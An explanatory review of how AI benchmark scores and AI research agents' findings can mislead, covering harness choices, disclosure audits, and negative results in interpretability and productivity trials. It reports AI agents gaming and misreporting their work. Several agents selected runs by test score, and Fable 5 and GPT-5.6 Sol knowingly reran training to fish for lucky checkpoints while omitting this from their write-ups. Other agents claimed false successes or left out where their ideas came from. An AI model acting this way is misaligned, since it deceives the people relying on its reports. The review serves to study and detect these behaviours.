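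*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. The opening of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9%. In November, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, but only with the adapted harness (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). ARC Prize's figure for the standard harness was 70.3%, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

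OpenAI had already argued for the adapted harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An agent plays better if it remembers what it has worked out, and customers can turn on the same two settings. The adapted run scored 99.9% and cost about $19,000, while the standard run scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000, so higher spending does not explain the higher score.

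The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, since the score came from the two together. The score from the adapted harness is a fair guide for someone who will use the model with those settings, but a poor basis for ranking it above a competitor that ran only in the standard harness, just as a tuned optimizer should not be ranked against an untuned one. The standard harness gives every model the same tools, but they may suit some models better than others. Readers therefore need both scores and the set-up used for each.

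The 99.9% was also the best score from several runs with different amounts of reasoning. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% at the highest setting and 98.4% at two others. Choosing the best score made little difference here, and ARC Prize published all the scores.

Companies can also choose how many attempts a model gets at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one correct answer in several attempts was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

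These figures are compatible. A model that is right 97% of the time would answer four questions in a row correctly only 89% of the time if its errors were independent. The single-try score suits a user who can check each answer, but someone automating a long task needs to know how consistent the model is.

Humanity's First Exam also involves selection in the opposite direction. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if failing it would look absurd and at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts. The exam is therefore good at finding unreliable behaviour, but its failure rates are probably higher than those for easy questions in general. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, at 92.4%.

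### What benchmark papers leave out

Readers can account for these choices only if they know about them. Mahdi Naser Moghadasi and Faezeh Ghaderi found two reports whose scores for the same model differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. After an afternoon of reading, they still could not tell which score to use. The reports had used different software around the model, and the official version had changed in the meantime.

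Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, checked how much is disclosed in eight well-known papers that introduced benchmarks for AI agents and four that introduced older question-and-answer or coding benchmarks. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in each category for how fully it described the benchmark version, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. The harness category did not apply to the four older benchmarks.

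The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. The best agent paper, AgentBench, scored 0.70, and the original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models, and without it a reader may be unable to tell a single attempt from the best of a thousand. None described its software environment precisely enough for someone else to recreate it.

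The agent papers scored worse because they reported less about versions, costs and failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness category pulled the average down, but their own scores contradict this, since the agent papers' average without that category would be 0.36.

One auditor scored every paper in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of the scores. Twelve famous papers are too few to represent the field. The audit covered the papers that introduced the benchmarks, some of them several years old, but not the later papers and company posts that use the benchmarks to advertise new models.

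The auditor found omissions in the twelve papers but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend that testing software record the details automatically, so that researchers don't have to remember to. Their checklist covers how many attempts the model made at each task, but not how many other models or set-ups the team tried before choosing the one it published.

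## AI research agents whose every run is recorded

A research agent is an AI system that designs, runs and writes up experiments with little human help. Because it works entirely on a computer, its logs can record every program it wrote, every run it started and every score it received, often along with its written reasoning. Anyone who has the logs can compare the finished paper with everything the agent tried.

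Researchers can also restart an agent hundreds of times on the same project and change one detail to see whether its choices change, which would be impractical with human teams.

### How two research agents chose what to report

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, ran such experiments on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that produce complete machine-learning papers. Both used language models that are now out of date, so the rates below describe the systems as they were in 2025.

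Luo and colleagues invented a task that the models could not have memorised. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system has to devise a method that learns the rule from labelled examples, then write a paper about it. The researchers looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, training on test data, choosing a flattering metric, and choosing among runs by their test scores.

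The researchers tested how the systems choose benchmarks by offering each one 20 datasets and asking it to pick four. The system saw only a code name and a previous best score for each dataset, and the scores were lower for harder datasets. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty groups. When the researchers removed the scores, this fell to 18%, about what chance would produce. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the order was random.

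To detect training on test data, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test labels. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in another. The logs suggested a different cause, because in these runs the system had made up its own data or used only part of the data supplied. Its papers sometimes left this out, which would have led readers to assume that the scores came from the real benchmark.

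To test the choice of metric, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. They then added label errors that lowered one of the scores. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, in all 20 runs Agent Laboratory reported only that measure, whether or not its score was higher. When the instructions listed the colour measure first, it usually reported both, but it omitted the colour score in three of the ten runs where that score was lower. Three omissions could easily be due to chance, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

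The evidence of selection by test score was much stronger. Both systems compare their own attempts as they work and carry the best one forward. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects, each with five attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores, so that the attempt with the best validation score had the worst test score. A system that chose by validation score, as is standard, would have kept choosing the same attempts.

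| System | Chose the attempt with the best validation score: before, after reversal | Chose the attempt with the worst validation score: before, after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5%, 43.5% | 1%, 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82%, 31.5% | 0%, 49% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials. The systems' developers had let the selecting model see the test scores, and it treated a high score as a sign of good research, so the behavior didn't require any intent to deceive. Hiding the scores until the choice was final would remove the problem. The experiment measured which attempt each system chose, but not how many points the choice added to its published results.

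### Near-identical reruns in InnovationEval

Agents from 2026 are far more capable, but at least two of them also selected lucky runs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. An agent has to invent a training method that improves on a strong baseline by as much as a recently published human method does. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

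Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond fabrication* that when both agents stopped making progress, they repeated almost the same training run many times, then submitted the best result for each dataset. This inflates a score more than picking one lucky run does. Suppose an agent makes twenty identical runs and tests each on four datasets, where scores vary independently with a standard deviation of one point. Submitting the run with the best average raises the agent's average score by an expected 0.93 points, while picking the best run separately for each dataset raises it by 1.87.

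The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some metrics, while Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating on purpose, confused or incoherent. Although an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision, the record also contains the reruns themselves.

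Fable 5's method turned out to bring no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods, and it made training much slower. The part of Sol's method that Epoch AI accepted as legitimate achieved 15% of the gain at similar training times. The 15% figure also accounts for speed, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how much the reruns added.

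The write-ups also left out where ideas had come from. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. It searched the supplied code for the name "SDPO" but never mentioned the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. SDPO had worked for its inventors, so Fable 5.1's negative results were more likely due to its implementation than to the idea.

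InnovationEval has so far used one human method and a handful of agents, so nobody knows how common such reruns are. But it shows that a leading model can knowingly make them and then write a paper that doesn't disclose them.

### Checking a paper against the logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the logs help in detecting such faults. For each of their four faults, they gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 projects, and half of each set had the fault. The model classified 51% of the projects correctly from the paper alone, no better than guessing, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. For selection by test score, it detected 32% of the cases from the paper alone and 67% with the full record, while its false alarm rate hardly changed.

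Some of these faults were artificial. The two systems seldom or never trained on test data, for example, so the researchers inserted this fault by hand and edited the logs to match. The inserted fault may have been easier or harder to spot than a natural one. Even with the full record, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of the papers the auditor flagged would have one. Such an audit can help a conference decide which papers to examine closely, but it is too unreliable to be used as grounds for rejection.

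Agents can also publish numbers that their own files do not support. The benchmark *Into the Unknown* asked nine agents to write follow-up papers on 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. A language model checked each paper's integrity before judging its scientific merit, and only 21 of the 135 papers passed. Commentators tended to call such failures fabrication.

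Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand to see whether the agents had invented their numbers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. For instance, an agent might report a score for one model that it had obtained with another. This is consistent with the benchmark's own judgments, in which papers often failed because the text did not match the code or because nobody could trace a number, and almost never because the agent had typed a result into its program or trained on test data.

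An obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for each published number. This check accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers, because they did appear in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels on the stored result. When the program certified a claim, human readers agreed in 78 of 85 cases. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the others were also genuine.

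When an agent reports a number from the wrong run, it may have copied the number by mistake or chosen it because it looked better, and the four-in-five figure does not distinguish between the two. Careless mistakes should make the agent's method look worse about as often as better, whereas selective reporting should mostly make it look better. Counting the errors in each direction would therefore help to tell them apart.

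The figure of 21 passes in 135 also depends on which language model grades the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions, it passed twice as many as the official judge had, but it ranked the companies' agents in the same order.

### Agents that reported negative results

Agents sometimes stop searching before they have a success to report. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers by human researchers that were not yet public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on a language model and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

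The agents proposed hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, tested them on small datasets they had assembled or generated themselves, and concluded that the hypotheses were false. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the language-model budget unspent. An agent seeking only a positive result could have used that money to keep looking for one.

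The reviewers rejected both papers, partly because the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents had presented negative results as real findings although their tests were too weak to support them. A repeat of one project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. Papers like these would make a literature look less biased towards success, but they could also discourage readers from pursuing ideas that nobody had properly tested.

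Agents in a much larger experiment showed some better habits. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote papers and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing them. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from, a direct safeguard against misattribution. Other agents could rerun the code behind every result, which may have encouraged the corrections.

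### Agents told to find a particular answer

Someone who uses an agent may also want a certain result. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would supply it when asked. They used international survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code and Codex each analysed the data 20 times with neutral instructions, and another 20 times with instructions to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support.

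Telling the agents to look for support for the hypothesis, rather than giving them neutral instructions, changed their estimates little. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 19% to 26% for Claude Code and from 23% to 25% for Codex, and both changes could be chance. The number of runs that concluded in favor of the hypothesis rose from three to five of 20 for Codex, but from two to 18 of 20 for Claude Code.

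Claude Code reached the opposite conclusion from similar numbers mainly because it stopped applying a rule set in advance. With neutral instructions, it cited a criterion it had set before seeing the results in half of its conclusions, such as requiring a significant negative effect on at least four of six outcomes. With the slanted instructions, it did so in only two of 20 conclusions. In three runs it loosened its standard instead, and in one of these it counted a result that missed the usual 5% threshold.

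The agents thus did not follow the instruction in their calculations, but Claude Code followed it in its conclusions. Rerunning the code and comparing the estimates would have revealed nothing wrong, even though anyone who read only the conclusions would have thought that the evidence had changed. Claude Code was obeying an explicit request, so the result does not show that it favours a hypothesis without being asked to. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents only that they were researchers who believed the hypothesis, neither agent's conclusions changed significantly.

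### Correcting a result by replaying the agent

An open-ended request can be enough to make AI agents report false findings. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which no effect existed and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the usual 5% false-positive rate. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%.

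A complete log is not enough to correct a result if the agent chose its test after looking at the data. An agent might notice that teenagers seem to differ from adults and run a single test on teenagers. The log would be complete and show only one test. But the agent would have tested something else if the data had looked different, so its chance of a false positive is higher than the nominal 5%.

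Gunsilius and colleagues estimate this hidden selection by resetting the agent and running it again on random parts of the data. They start from the agent's reported p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. They run the agent's chosen analysis on many subsamples and separate those in which its p-value is at least as low as the reported one from the rest. Then they let the agent start afresh on subsamples of both kinds and count how often it chooses the same analysis. The correction is

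corrected p = p × (chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is p or lower / overall chance of choosing it).

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03. When replayed on subsamples of the data, it chooses the same analysis in 60% of those where the analysis looks at least this good and in 20% of the others. If there were no effect, 3% of datasets would look this good, so the overall chance of choosing the analysis would be 0.03 × 60% + 0.97 × 20%, or about 21%. The 60% rate is about 2.8 times this overall chance, so the corrected p-value is about 0.085, which is not significant at the 5% level. An agent that chose the same analysis whatever the data looked like would need no correction.

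In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to about 5%. Gunsilius and colleagues also tried their method on real data. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to restrain its search. An agent's account of its own restraint is therefore a poor substitute for measuring it. With data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the same choice every time.

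The method works only if the agent chooses the same analysis often enough for anyone to estimate how often, which is unlikely after a request as vague as "find me something interesting". The agent must also behave similarly on smaller samples and describe its analysis accurately, and the misattributed numbers in *Into the Unknown* are a reason to check that. Replays are slow, because agents can take many thousands of times longer to choose an analysis than a computer takes to run it. Finally, the correction covers only the agent's choices. It can't account for a person who reads the results and rewrites the instructions, because that person can't repeat the decision without knowing the results.

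### Whether training preserves the habit of admitting failure

Most people who use an agent will read its report and not its logs, so they rely on the underlying model to admit failure. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not directly reward a model for saying when its answer is wrong. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested how this training affects a model's tendency to admit errors.

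They started with a small language model that they had taught to admit when it failed to solve a puzzle. Each puzzle required using arithmetic to combine four given numbers into a target number. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for solving puzzles, and repeated the training 20 times with different seeds. The trained models solved similar shares of the puzzles, from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

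The average share of failures admitted fell only slightly, from 68% before the training to 63% after it, and ten models admitted more of their failures than the original had. Training therefore had an unpredictable effect on how often models admitted failures, rather than steadily reducing it. When the models did not admit a failure, they either said nothing about it or claimed success. They falsely claimed success after 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run.

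In one test, Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data the same and changed only how the computer divided each batch of examples, which affects only rounding. The share of admitted failures still ranged from 19% to 85%. They suspected that the habit drifted because the training did not specify when to show it. To test this, they trained models to use a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." Without a rule for when to use the phrase, the models used it between 0% and 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined its use, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

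Feng and colleagues made the models more consistent by penalising them for drifting from their original behaviour on failed attempts, but the smallest models then solved fewer puzzles. Admissions of failure also varied widely in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, though their ability to solve puzzles varied more too. Puzzles are much simpler than research reports, so the exact figures may not carry over to research agents. Still, if a developer trains one model and publishes the finding that it admits its failures, another model trained the same way could behave quite differently.

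### What the agents' logs imply about human researchers

Even when every run is logged, a developer still decides which of an agent's papers to show. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to a conference and announce only the accepted ones. The developers of The AI Scientist v2 did disclose that they had submitted three papers to a workshop, and that one scored above the threshold for acceptance.

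The rates found in agents can't simply be applied to people. Human researchers' careers depend on positive results, but they also have reputations to lose and can't rerun an analysis as quickly. In some respects they may be more biased than agents. The 73 teams in the immigration study recorded their views on immigration policy beforehand, and those opposed to immigration found slightly more negative effects on average than neutral teams did. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to hold the same view, the agents' average estimates did not become more negative.

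That study also partly shows how people search. A sample of 20 teams ran about 1.8 times as many models as their plans implied. Across all the teams, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded. People's conclusions can therefore depart from their estimates too, as Claude Code's did. But the record leaves out anything the teams tried and discarded before submitting their work.

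The low detection rate from papers alone probably applies to human work too, although an experienced reviewer might do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. A person who reran an experiment until it came out well could write the same paper as GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning the reruns. Reviewers seldom catch human researchers doing this, but that is weak evidence that it seldom happens. Epoch AI found the agents' reruns because it had the transcripts. To check SDPO in the same way, it would need a record of every run behind the human paper, including those the researchers abandoned.

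## Negative results in safety research and when to believe them

A complete record of an agent's or a person's runs would show which experiments failed, but not whether a failure is a good reason to give up the idea behind it. One case of this problem in AI safety research involves the sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The case is well documented because several groups tested the method, published mostly unfavourable results and argued in public about what those results meant.

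### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. These are hard to read because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A list of activations x is then a weighted sum of directions f, one for each concept:

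x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ.

For any one token, almost all the weights a are zero, since a sentence about cats has little to do with tax law or bridges.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions and weights. Its encoder converts x into a much longer list z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

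where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second penalises large entries in z and so pushes most of them to zero, with λ setting how hard. Each entry of z is called a feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, recall a famous example in which Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer.

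Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a real language model, so researchers can't directly check whether an autoencoder has found them. They can instead test whether its features are useful for something.

### Google DeepMind's test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described such a test in an online post in March 2025. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with hard safety problems, they should already help with an easier one. They chose detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when it contained a jailbreak, text designed to get around a model's safeguards.

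The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The second classifier did the same with one or a few of the autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations. The team expected this version to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier with a few meaningful inputs is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

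They trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training prompts. Some test prompts, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters, only looked harmful.

On these unfamiliar prompts the linear probe's AUC was 0.999, where 1 is perfect. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training prompts. About twenty features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team suspected that it had trained its autoencoders on too little conversation, but training them further on chats closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders had also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts.

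The autoencoder was useful in one way: its features revealed that the harmless training prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could have relied on question marks instead of harmful content. The team cleaned up such differences before the comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues decided to put less work into improving autoencoders and to keep them as one tool among others. They doubted that the method would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had over-invested in it, though they did not call it useless. Their own experiment alone would not have changed their minds. They were also influenced by other groups' failures with related tasks and by how few clear successes anyone had reported.

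### Tests on more tasks and on invented data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders improved results on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they picked the standard method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They then added autoencoder probes to the candidates, picked again, and attributed any rise in the test score to the autoencoders. They also made the tasks harder by using few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels or test data from a different source. The autoencoders brought no consistent gain under any of these conditions.

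In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe several apparent successes that disappeared on closer inspection. Autoencoders seemed to win on data with many wrong labels when the researchers compared each method's best test score, but the advantage vanished when they chose by validation score. Reading a whole passage instead of its last token raised the autoencoders' share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% against a baseline that could also read the whole passage. The researchers had wanted autoencoders to win. If they had stopped earlier, they could have published a positive paper with a weak baseline, as several inventors of optimizers did.

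The two studies are less independent than they look. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released. A fault in that collection could have affected both, though Kantamneni and Engels repeated their core results on a Llama model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used synthetic data to avoid the problem of unknown concepts. They generated 3,200 random directions and built each artificial activation from about twenty of them, so they knew exactly what an autoencoder should find. They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with the correct number of features and sparsity.

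When all the directions were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, and the other three types recovered almost none. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is probably the case in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. All four still reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well without finding most of the directions that make them up, and the ones found here were mainly the most common.

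Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on real language models, holding parts of some autoencoders at or near random values. These handicapped versions scored nearly as well as normal ones on the usual measures, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily a language model could describe their features and 0.69 against 0.72 for using those features to detect concepts. On a test of editing facts in the model, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

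This result is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it sounds, because the restriction on learning was sometimes mild. In the version that generally came closest to a normal autoencoder, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. With the directions completely fixed, one type of autoencoder reproduced 58% of the variation instead of 85%. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not as a verdict against autoencoders. A good score is poor evidence that a normal autoencoder has found real concepts if a near-random one can also get it.

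### The defenders' reply

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but think people have drawn too broad a conclusion from them. In the tasks where autoencoders failed, the researcher names a concept in advance and uses the autoencoder to detect, strengthen or remove it. Simple methods are good at this. A linear probe uses the original activations, while an autoencoder's features contain at most the same information and usually less. Researchers can also strengthen a concept by prompting, for example by asking the model to talk about a bridge.

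The defenders recommend autoencoders for finding concepts that nobody has named. A researcher who wants to know which qualities of a headline attract readers can list the features that predict clicks and read their descriptions. A linear probe can't produce such a list, because it is trained to detect a concept that someone has already chosen.

The distinction fits the evidence fairly well, including Google DeepMind's discovery of the question marks. It is also convenient for the defenders, who had themselves used autoencoders to generate hypotheses this way. A new application also needs its own strong baselines. Kantamneni and Engels used ordinary probes to find similar faults in datasets, although they said that autoencoders made the work considerably easier.

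Some researchers have since moved to different tools. Kantamneni is now a lead author of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). In this method, one copy of a language model describes activations in words and another tries to rebuild them from the description. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Cammarata, at the company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people misread the main evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons without a second model to untangle them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues support this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a study of neurons in language models.

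The sparse autoencoder has gone from the field's main hope to one of several competing tools. The negative results contributed to this shift but did not refute the method.

### Four tests for a negative result

How far a negative result should lower confidence in a method depends on how likely the experiment was to succeed if the method works. The rule is the counterpart of the one for reported wins:

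odds after a negative result = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate).

Suppose a method has an even chance of working. If an experiment with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate finds no effect, that chance falls to 17%. With only 20% power, it falls to 46%, so the reader has learned almost nothing. The first thing to check is therefore whether there were enough runs to detect an effect of the expected size. A confidence interval shows this better than the words "no significant difference" because it shows which effect sizes the data rule out.

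A second check is whether the researchers put **equal effort into tuning** the method and the baseline. In a paper that reports a failure, the method that failed is the side most likely to be neglected, just as the baseline is in a paper that reports a success. Google DeepMind's test does well here, since the team retrained its autoencoders in several ways and had every reason to want them to succeed. The study of 113 tasks is a little weaker. A reader commented on the companion post that the study used the same layer of the model for every task, chosen because it suited the baselines best on average. Someone who replied conceded that this could favour the baselines somewhat but doubted that it made a big difference.

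The experiment also needs a **positive control**, a case where the set-up is known to be able to succeed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a bug would have produced a negative result whether or not the effect exists. A negative result from an experiment with 80% power then lowers the probability of the effect from 50% to only 31%, instead of 17%. A successful control removes most of the doubt about a bug.

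In Korznikov and colleagues' easier setting, TopK found nearly all the hidden directions, so the task was possible and the other three types failed because of their own limitations. In the harder setting, none of the four types recovered even half of the directions, and it is less clear how many any method could have found.

Google DeepMind's linear probe is only a partial control. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but with the probe's AUC at 0.999, the autoencoder could at best match it. The test was still worth running because the team would have found a near-match encouraging. Afterwards, though, the team was unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe at this task. The reader who objected to the choice of layer had the same doubt about the 113 tasks, since some of them may depend on many concepts at once.

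The claim drawn from a negative result should be no broader than the test. Suppose a test shows that certain autoencoders detect harmful intent less well than a linear probe. This doesn't show that autoencoders fail to find a model's real concepts, because the model may have no single concept of harmful intent to find.

Lee's *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* divides failures into three types. A failure is Type A if the method was flawed, for example because the sample was too small. It is Type B if a sound experiment found no effect, and Type C if nobody can tell which of these happened. Lee considers Type B results almost always informative, but thinks a Type A failure is worth publishing only if others are likely to repeat the mistake.

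The autoencoder case is difficult for the scheme because the label depends on the claim as well as the experiment. Google DeepMind's result is Type B as a comparison of two detectors and Type C as a judgement on autoencoders in general. A database that stored one letter for each experiment would lose this distinction. Lee calls the classification preliminary and untested, and proposes to check whether language models predict clinical trial outcomes better when given past failures sorted this way.

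### Did AI tools slow programmers down?

The same tests can be applied to a trial of AI programming tools. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studies how much AI speeds up software work, partly because AI that speeds up AI research could make progress much faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial.

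Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI. Most of those who could used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. The researchers estimated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

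Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer. Afterward, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had forecast a 39% saving, and machine learning experts 38%.

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Its lower end is close to zero, but the whole interval is far from the expected 24% saving, so the trial is much better evidence against a large speed-up than for a slowdown. The size of the slowdown also depends on the analysis. Becker and colleagues reported both the 34% difference between the plain averages and a figure of 19%, which adjusts for the AI tasks being slightly harder according to the programmers' own forecasts.

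Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, which could suggest unequal effort, but the researchers gave them training, and those with earlier experience slowed down about as much as the others. Performance also did not clearly improve over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Better prompting or more computing might still have helped, and Becker and colleagues list this among ten possible factors for which their evidence was unclear. They found support for five others, including project size and how well the programmers already knew the projects.

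The trial had no positive control, such as a set of tasks on which AI was known to save time. However, tasks that the programmers expected to take long generally did, with correlations of about 0.6. This offers some reassurance about the measurements, since it shows that the recorded times were not just noise.

According to the paper, the result may not apply to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. METR (2025) describes trying to convey these limits to people who would see only one graph. Its staff considered a title about programmers overestimating AI, which was the more robust finding and fitted better with their own belief that AI was advancing quickly. They decided that this would play down the slowdown they had measured, so they put the slowdown in the title and added as much as they could about who had taken part and on what projects.

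### METR's later estimates

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026:

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but this is weak evidence that AI still made no difference, because METR itself considers the data unreliable. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say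 how long a task had taken.

A trial will underestimate how much time AI saves if it leaves out the tasks where AI saves the most. The second trial is therefore an ambiguous failure in Lee's sense, even though it had more than three times as many tasks as the first. It doesn't show that the first trial was wrong, because the first trial tested older tools and its result may now be out of date, like many findings about language models.

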